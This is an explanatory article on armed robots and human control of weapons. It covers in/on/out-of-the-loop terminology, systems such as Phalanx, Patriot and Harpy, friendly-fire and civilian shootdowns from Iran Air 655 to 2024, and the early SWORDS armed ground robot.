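# Armed robots and human control of weapons, from the first deployments to 2026

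## What it means to have a human in, on or out of the loop

Armed robots and partly autonomous weapons are machines that use sensors and software to do part of an attack, such as spotting a target, following it, aiming and sometimes firing. They range from ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles to drones that dive into radar stations. Automatic air defences are decades old. Since the mid-2000s, militaries have added ground robots with guns, border turrets and new kinds of flying munition. By April 2017, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had listed 381 military systems with autonomous functions, in service or in development, for *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). They found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

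The debate about these weapons is over how much of an attack should be left to people. Much of it relies on the image of a loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which a person may or may not have a place. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, acknowledges the image's appeal as a simplified way to express how people relate to automated processes. The easiest way to see what it leaves out is to break an attack into steps.

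### The steps of an attack

In military usage, an engagement is an attack on one target, from the decision to fire to the impact. The steps before it are detecting an object, identifying it and tracking it as it moves. The engagement itself consists of deciding to attack, firing and, if there is still a chance, aborting before impact by switching the weapon off or steering the munition away. A person or a machine can do each of these six steps, so SIPRI's researchers study autonomy function by function. Software that picks targets raises far more legal and moral worries than software that steers a vehicle.

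Identification is probably the step where human and machine work differ most. A soldier at a checkpoint asks who someone is and what they are up to, while software compares sensor readings with stored patterns or limits. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry against incoming missiles, identifies a target by whether it is getting closer, whether its path will hit the place the gun defends, and how fast it is moving. It cannot engage anything outside a preset speed range, which the crew can adjust. That may be enough to identify a missile over open sea. Border turrets from Israel and South Korea recognise people chiefly by heat and movement, and SIPRI concluded that they therefore cannot tell a civilian from a soldier.

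### In, on and out

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is on. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons roughly this way in *Losing Humanity* (2012), its case for banning fully autonomous weapons.

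A weapon with a human in the loop does not attack if that person does nothing, whereas one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack unless the person stops it.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't measure how much time or information the person has. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, has a human in the loop, but the operator receives a recommended response a split second after the system detects a rocket and must decide at once whether to fire. The C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx that the United States first deployed to bases in Iraq in 2005, is harder to classify. A US Army publication described an operator certifying each target, which would put a person in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, described a veto that the operator has half a second to use and will seldom want to use against the system's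 recommendation. Human Rights Watch concluded from cases like this that some supervision is too limited to count, and its term "fully autonomous weapon" includes weapons that have a person on the loop in name only.

### Remotely operated, semi-autonomous, autonomous

Militaries also use a second set of terms, which partly overlaps with the loop terms. A remotely operated weapon is moved and fired by a person at a distance. That distance does not determine how autonomous a weapon is. A person makes the final decision to fire from a Predator drone, even though its crew may be half a world away from the target, while a Phalanx can select its own targets with its crew aboard the same ship.

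US policy also defines two terms based on who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued Directive 3000.09, allows a semi-autonomous system's software to find potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. The operator must have chosen the target or a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks; a model of tank is too broad a choice.

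A drone that loses its radio link can still be semi-autonomous. If a pilot marks a truck and jamming then cuts the connection, the drone's terminal guidance (software that steers it through the last stretch) can still carry it into the truck. The drone is semi-autonomous in this case because a person chose the truck.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the Pentagon's categories to the loop terms one to one: semi-autonomous means in the loop, human-supervised means on the loop, and autonomous means out of the loop. The Pentagon's own glossary uses "autonomous" more broadly and includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out soon after the first version of the directive appeared. A supervised Phalanx is therefore autonomous in the Pentagon's terms and "on the loop" in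 the primer's. In 2012, Human Rights Watch preferred to call such defences "automatic" because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting.

Britain's defence ministry set a different threshold in 2017, reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, a standard that no missile homing on a radar signal could meet. The United States opposed such tests in a 2024 submission to the United Nations, arguing that technical criteria go out of date and that what matters is whether people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated or simple its software. A government's statement that it has no autonomous weapons therefore means little unless one knows which definition it is using.

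### Three weapons, step by step

SIPRI and Human Rights Watch describe three weapons in enough detail to show which tasks are done by a human and which by the weapon. Sentry Tech is an Israeli gun turret on the Gaza border that soldiers fire from a distant control room. The Phalanx is a last-ditch defence, considered here in its supervised mode, which SIPRI assumes is standard for such weapons. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that flies over an area until it finds a radar, then dives into it.

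| Step | Sentry Tech (remote-controlled gun) | Phalanx (missile defence) | Harpy (radar-hunting munition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine, by cameras and heat sensors | Machine, by radar | Machine, by a seeker tuned to radar signals |
| Identify | Operator, over video and audio | Machine, from path and speed | Machine, from the signal |
| Track | Machine, until the operator takes over | Machine | Machine |
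| Decide | Operator | Machine, within preset limits | Machine, by rules set before launch |
| Fire | Operator | Machine | Machine, by diving |
| Abort | Operator, by holding or ceasing fire | Operator, if quick enough | Nobody |

Even with Sentry Tech, a machine does the first watching, and the soldier gets involved when it sends an alert. The soldier then has more information than in most such systems, because he or she can speak to the person at the fence, give a warning and see how the person reacts before deciding whether to shoot. The Phalanx operator handles only the last step and has only seconds to do it. With the Harpy, people make their decisions before launch, when they choose the area where it can attack and the route it will fly, and they have no role after that.

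### One weapon in several categories

The same weapon can have a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on its settings. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, has three modes. In the first, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the input that lets it shoot. In the second, the turret fires by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. Its maker, DODAAM, told reporters that every customer had set it to keep a human in the loop.

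SIPRI calls the ability to switch between these modes sliding autonomy. It is useful to militaries because the time available to respond varies. With missile defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on what is coming and how soon it will arrive. The US Navy's Aegis system, which can both attack and defend, has a fully automatic mode that crews reserve for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

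The name of a mode does not always match the operator's role in it. The Harop, a later relative of the Harpy, has a fully autonomous mode and one that SIPRI labels human-in-the-loop. In the second, according to SIPRI, the munition searches for preset types of target while an operator supervises and can abort until a few seconds before impact, which sounds much more like having a human on the loop.

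Sometimes procedure, rather than a switch, determines whether a human is in or on the loop. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. In use they are therefore reportedly semi-autonomous, though new orders could quickly change that.

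Ordinary homing missiles raise the same difficulty. The Pentagon counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the target they chose. If they fired the same missile at a stretch of sea where some enemy ship might be sailing, the missile would select the target. An inspector could not tell which way a missile would be used by examining it, because the hardware is the same in both cases.

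### Judgment before the shot

People can also exercise judgment long before anyone fires. The United States argued this in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the weapons talks in Geneva. Engineers decide what a sensor will respond to, such as radio frequencies that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Commanders write the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, and choose where to switch the weapon on and for how long. US officials compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery, which armies also aim at areas of land.

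They were sceptical, too, of the idea that the final button matters most. An operator may control every function of a weapon, but one who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations is exercising little judgment or none. Automation might even improve judgment by taking routine tasks away and leaving time to understand the wider situation. (It might, though the half-second veto on the C-RAM suggests that militaries can spend the time they save on speed.)

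Crews can launch the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile at an area where it searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them without further approval, so human judgment has to come before launch. The operator must assess whether friendly forces or civilians in that area are at risk, and program the missile accordingly. If that assessment is wrong, the only remaining safeguard is the missile's radar, which can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings as targets.

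### Why the two sides weigh these moments differently

Both sides appeal to the same three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to protect civilians.

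Human Rights Watch concluded that a robot could not follow these rules. It argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions, and that proportionality requires a subjective balancing of harm against gain. The United States considers the robot's ability the wrong test, because commanders make the legal judgments and nobody needs to program the machine to make them. The people who use the weapon stay responsible for what it does. On that view, a decision about place, time and type of target can satisfy the law before the weapon has found anything. Some lawyers have defended an unsupervised border turret on similar grounds. The turret cannot recognise a civilian, but they argue that it does not have to in a zone where one can reasonably assume there are none and where circumstances make force proportionate. Others think that its inability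 to recognise civilians makes the unsupervised mode unlawful anywhere.

The disagreement is sharpest over targets that nobody has seen. In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States listed, among the ways to use autonomy, striking specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. When SIPRI announced a joint report with the International Committee of the Red Cross, it described nearly the same thing as the main concern, that the surroundings trigger the weapon and the user neither knows nor chooses the particular target. Article 36 (2013), a British campaign group, had already called for a legal duty to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control, meaning that a person must have real and informed control over it. By that standard, approving a type of target and an area in advance is not enough, because it leaves out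 the decision about each individual attack. The Dutch government spoke instead of a "wider loop" in which commanders exercise control while planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a committee of academics and campaigners on robot arms control, thought that too permissive.

The critics' best argument is that circumstances can change between a commander's approval and the weapon's strike. US officials partly conceded this in a 2018 paper, giving the example of a ceasefire reached after a commander has authorised an attack but before the weapon strikes. Although the target was lawful when the commander approved it, nobody would have intended the strike. The officials proposed building weapons that finish an attack within the time the commander had in mind, or else stop or request approval again. This is reasonable for a ship's gun that fires within seconds at an incoming target.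 It is harder to apply to the newest version of the Harpy in SIPRI's survey, which can circle for nine hours, because the commander's information about the ground below may be nine hours old by the end.

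## Air defences that could fire on their own, 1980 to 2007

Navies let weapons fire by themselves long before armies tried it with ground robots, mainly because ships had so little time to react. A warship may have only a minute and a half between detecting a low-flying missile and being hit by it. Targets also seemed easier to identify at sea, since a fast object heading straight at a ship in open water is rarely harmless. (The Pentagon later exempted defences of this kind from the special approval it required for other autonomous weapons.) The worst American accidents of the period happened where that assumption failed, in skies full of airliners or friendly aircraft.

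### A ship's time budget

A missile flying a few metres above the waves stays behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radar waves slightly downwards. For an antenna 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the sum is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second needs 32.

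The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. If they want to hit the missile 10 kilometres out, to leave room for a second attempt, an interceptor averaging 800 metres per second needs 12.5 seconds to get there. That leaves about 46 seconds to detect the slower missile, identify it and decide whether to fire, and about eight seconds for the faster one. Eight seconds is enough time for one sailor to report a contact and another to ask for a repeat. Doubling the height of the antenna would add only 25 seconds for the slower missile and nine for the faster. An enemy can also fire several missiles at once.

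Bases on land have a similar problem with ballistic missiles, which come down steeply and fast, and with rockets and mortar shells, which the C-RAM targeted in Iraq.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The Phalanx, which the US Navy began fielding in 1980, combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a rapid-fire gun on one mount. If it opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres per second is five seconds away, and one flying at more than 750 metres per second is less than two seconds away, so the crew has to set the gun's limits in advance. The crew can also leave the gun in automatic mode but put it on "hold fire".

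Aegis works on a much larger scale. It links a cruiser's or destroyer's long-range radar to its computers, displays and missiles, follows many objects at once and shares its tracks with other ships. Crews can keep the decision to fire or hand it to the computers under preset rules, which the navy calls doctrine. Outside the fully automatic mode, several people have to act before a missile is launched. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the captain turned a firing key, the officer coordinating air defence gave the order to take the target, and a missile supervisor pressed a button marked "firing authorize". Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, a limit that Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed afterwards.

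Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was told by one of the manufacturer's engineers that they had adapted Safeguard's control logic.

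That logic made sense for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few harmless objects fly and a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its software too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the army came out of the war trusting the mode. Hawley also objected that the mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement under way.

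### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. A missile from the Vincennes hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship's radar detected it, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

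The first mistake was to link a military radio code to the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to an electronic challenge, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, but about three minutes into the flight the sailor in charge of identification briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had selected the airliner on his screen without moving the zone from which his equipment received replies. The zone did not follow a selected target automatically, and it was still over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen the senior officers were watching.

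Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track, and it recorded the aircraft climbing throughout. But in the last half minute, the petty officer who kept track of the tactical picture called out falling altitudes over the internal circuit, and by the end he was yelling. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The air-defence adviser to the captain, Will Rogers, had the same figures on his console but passed the reports on to Rogers without checking them. The adviser told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

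Rogers had told his superiors that he would engage at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to keep the other pointed at the gunboats that books fell off the desks. The crew sent repeated warnings, but they began addressing those on the military frequency to an "Iranian F-14", and the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the civilian emergency channel. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, some 18 nautical miles away, judged the same aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

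The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude reports had mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably had not decided the outcome. The aircraft had come from a military airfield and was heading for the ship without answering, and at 13,000 feet it could still have attacked. Waiting longer also seemed dangerous because an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles the year before. Crowe's argument explains why Rogers felt threatened, but Fogarty's findings suggest that the altitude mattered more than Crowe thought. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the information in the ship's computers.

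The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistake. Crowe had said that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which compared that account with Fogarty's report.

Iran Air 655 is weak evidence against automatic fire, because people took each step in the missile launch and the ship's one working Phalanx, though in automatic mode, was on hold fire. The public version of the inquiry omits the section on Aegis doctrine, so outsiders cannot tell which automatic rules were active. Doctors whom Fogarty consulted suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

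Still, the design of the equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so a senior officer had to look down at a small readout to check it. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 analysis, counts the Vincennes among several accidents to which poor software development and procurement contributed. Fogarty's recommendations partly support that view. He asked the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the listening zone follow the selected target. He also wanted crews to train with simulated airliners flying near hostile aircraft. Defence secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Carlucci had it withdrawn.

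### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Patriot case, the machine gave its crew wrong information. On the night of 22 March, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

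The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a long chain of causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had to reach their battalion headquarters through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

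The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. US Central Command also blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

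The second shootdown, on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also classified it as a missile. Each report made the other units more confident in the error, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

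In Hawley's account, Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, and commanders liked having the chance of a second look. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the engagement ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft instead.

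The accounts may be closer than they look, since Hawley says the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire. But they differ on whether anyone meant to shoot. If Hawley is right, the crews had improvised a way of requiring human consent, and it failed because the officer who gave the order did not know, or had forgotten, that making a launcher ready would also let it fire. An army board recommended a reprimand for that officer, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

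The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none did any damage. But the board saw a problem in the army's use of a largely automatic system, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one.

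At that ratio, even a very accurate system will make dangerous mistakes. Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is a very low error rate, about one per 20,000 flights, but they were two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent. An operator who has learned that the system almost always identifies aircraft correctly may wrongly assume that its proposals to fire are almost always right too.

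The board also criticised the main IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the poor connections between different air defences. It wondered why nobody had ever won enough support to fix IFF properly. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### Hawley on supervision

People on the Vincennes misreported correct data, whereas the Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications from the computer. Telling crews to rely on the computer would have helped on the Vincennes, but it contributed to the Patriot errors. Hawley attributes those errors to the army having given its crews a job that people do badly.

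Major General Michael Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate in 2004, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator watches a system that is nearly always right and has to notice the rare error. By then he or she may have lost track of what is happening and has only seconds to catch up. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley divided the blame between designers, who had automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the result, and crews, who trusted it too readily. He put most of the responsibility on earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders, since the crews had done what the army taught them. Researchers have since run experiments on this tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, which is called automation bias.

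Between the two wars with Iraq, the army had reduced its crews' experience and training, on the common assumption that a more automatic system needs less skill. Hawley argued that it needs more, because anyone who is to overrule the software has to know how it reaches its conclusions and when they are likely to be wrong. If a crew lacks that knowledge, he wrote, the system is in effect fully automated.

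Hawley had reason to feel vindicated, which may have influenced his account. He had warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But two shootdowns cannot show how often good supervisors catch an error, and Hawley conceded that his field can predict the kinds of mistake people will make much better than their number or timing. He did not want to abolish automatic fire, because he thought a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm an operator who insisted on checking everything.

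He also complained about the requirement that systems such as Patriot remain under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience the requirement had little effect on how the army built or used these systems. Officials could say they had met it by putting "a warm body" at the controls.

### What the army changed

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake but left Patriot largely unable to do its job, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before a crew can get permission from another headquarters. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

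The army also replaced the standby workaround with a dedicated control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so Patriot has a human in the loop rather than on the loop. Unlike standby, it does not depend on everyone remembering what "ready" will do. Instructors began to use scenarios like the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews how to question the system's classifications.

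Training did not get much longer, however. Hawley's team and the army's air defence school tried a course built on repeated practice with hard cases, with good results. Units could then buy the equipment, but the army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

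Other problems that worried the Defense Science Board also persisted. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile; both aviators ejected safely. Investigators found repeated IFF faults and a data link that kept dropping out, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the watch officer for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The officer could order a halt but was still working out what had happened.

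### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The first reports made the gun sound like a robot out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), repeating a story from the Saturday Star, described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty.

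The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account four days after the accident. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that the gun was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart, that technicians had just finished repairing it, and that the fatal burst lasted an eighth of a second.

In January 2008 a board of inquiry traced the accident to a mechanical fault. According to the journalist Neo Semono, a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor control. The technology news site ITWeb reported that the board and a police investigation both ruled out software and human negligence. On those findings, Lohatla was not a case of a machine choosing the wrong target, and nobody could have stopped such a short burst once it had begun. There had been a better chance to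 prevent the accident earlier, when a pin failed on a similar gun in another country, but nobody reported that failure.

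## The first armed ground robots and sentry guns, 2003 to 2018

Three months after the Lohatla inquiry blamed a mechanical fault, technology websites ran a similar story about the US Army's armed SWORDS robots. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) wrongly reported that the robots had turned their guns on their own side almost as soon as they reached Iraq, and that the army had retired them. The robots could not choose a target or fire without an operator, and in April 2008 they were still in Iraq, sitting behind sandbags.

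### A bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun

SWORDS began when some of the soldiers who disposed of roadside bombs asked for an armed version of a robot they already used, the Talon. The Talon was a small tracked robot made by Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, engineers from the company and the army's Picatinny Arsenal needed only six months and about $2 million to arm one, using a gun mount already on the market and a standard M249 machine gun. Soldiers tried a prototype in Kuwait in late 2003 (Holland Michel and Gettinger, *The Drone Revolution Revisited*, 2016).

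The operator drove the robot with two joysticks and watched video from its cameras on a portable screen. To fire, the operator had to identify a target on the video and press a button, so SWORDS was a remotely operated weapon with a human in the loop. Bob Quinn, who ran the Talon business, said the only difference from an ordinary soldier was that the weapon was up to half a mile away. He also claimed that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS, because the robot held the gun steady.

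The army planned to send 18 armed Talon robots to Iraq in the spring of 2005, but safety problems delayed them for two more years. According to *Robot Soldiers* (2007), a reposted Wired report, Talons occasionally spun out of control, which was a nuisance in bomb disposal but would have been much worse with a machine gun attached. A weak radio signal could also delay an order by as much as eight seconds. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) gives the robot's top speed as seven feet (2.1 metres) per second, at which it would travel 17 metres in that time. Someone could also walk in front of the gun between the operator's order and the shot.

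Charlie Dean managed the robot for Foster-Miller and Michael Zecca managed it for the army, and their 2006 briefing lists the changes the army requested. The robot could no longer fire on the move, because nothing stabilised its gun. The controls showed the operator when the link was poor and required a set sequence to arm and fire. A kill switch could shut the robot down even beyond its normal working range. Zecca told Wired that SWORDS now ignored any command that did not arrive at once. This prevented late shots, but the gun might not fire when a soldier needed it.

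In the army's tests, interference affected the radio link and the video picture sometimes disappeared, though the testers found no safety problem. The army had asked for control from up to 1,000 metres. The first version had a planned range of 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight between operator and robot, and 100 to 200 metres without one. Operators struggled to aim and follow targets until they had more training, and they could not measure the distance to a target, so Quinn's claim about the nickel was probably optimistic. Zecca admitted to National Defense magazine that the testing "has been a struggle". Magnuson's article in the magazine, *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, reported a plan to send up to 83 robots.

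### Behind sandbags

In the summer of 2007, the army sent three SWORDS robots to the 3rd Infantry Division. The commander in Iraq had them used as fixed guns, with sandbags weighing down the chassis. "Why not just put it on a tripod", Quinn asked Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Dean and Zecca had pictured SWORDS patrolling outside a base, watching streets and clearing rooms ahead of the troops. The robots did guard duty and surveillance instead, and they never fired in combat. Holland Michel and Gettinger date the robots' stay in Iraq to between 2007 and 2009.

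The army had also authorised 80 more under an urgent request. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (Ward, 2007) reports that an army spokesman told National Defense in August 2007 that limited funding was delaying them. Zecca told Wired that SWORDS was "not a priority for the Army, yet". By spring 2008 the office responsible for buying equipment had still not asked for the money, and nobody built the 80 robots.

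StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007), a brief item on a military news site, reported that the commander of the brigade with the three robots had asked for twenty more. But Quinn thought the army had no tactics for armed robots and too few robots to develop any. An army colonel involved in the programme similarly said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot", and added that the robots were unreliable.

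### What moved, and when

The story that SWORDS robots had rebelled began at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008. Someone asked Kevin Fahey, who ran the army's ground combat programmes, what had happened to SWORDS. He said the gun had moved when it was not supposed to. It had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Popular Mechanics wrote that the army had pulled the robots off the battlefield, and other sites added the claim that the robots had mutinied.

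Fahey corrected the story within days. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, a post on Wired's defence blog Danger Room, quotes his email saying that SWORDS was "still deployed". Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend and gave the causes of three uncommanded movements during development. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* corrected the site's earlier report of a rebellion. Years later, Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, gave another version, in which a robot had moved by itself in front of senior officers.

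| Account | What moved | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahey, for the army | The gun turret | He gave no date | The army lost confidence and stopped using SWORDS as planned |
| Black, for Foster-Miller | The robot, three times: a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a motor that overheated on a slope and shut off, so that the robot slid downhill | Before the 2006 safety certification | The company doubled the wiring and soldering |
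| Magnuson, looking back | The chassis | At a demonstration shortly before deployment | The robots went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust" |

All three accounts are consistent with no one having been hurt and no gun having fired without an order. They conflict mostly over dates. In a press release quoted in the magazine Strange Horizons, Foster-Miller also denied any uncommanded movement since the early tests, in Iraq or anywhere else. If Magnuson is right about a demonstration shortly before the robots left in 2007, the company's list was probably incomplete. Alternatively, the demonstration may have been one of the three incidents and happened earlier than he thought. Foster-Miller had a commercial reason to deny problems. Fahey was answering a question from the audience, and reporters found him vague, but his remark about lost confidence fits the army's decision to keep the robots where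 they could not roll.

The design also makes the mutiny implausible. Dean and Zecca's briefing shows that the gun could swing only 30 degrees to either side, so the whole robot would have had to turn round to aim at soldiers behind it. The faults Black listed were in wiring, soldering and a motor, and none involved a software error in telling friend from enemy.

Fahey blamed haste, since the army had developed SWORDS under an urgent request, without time for thorough engineering. He warned that if an armed robot did something really bad, the army might not be able to field another for 10 to 20 years.

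### Shay's case against arming robots

Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay, an army officer studying at the Naval War College, thought the army had been wise to stop, whatever its reasons. In *Pandora's Box*, Shay (2010) advised commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan, even with a human in the loop.

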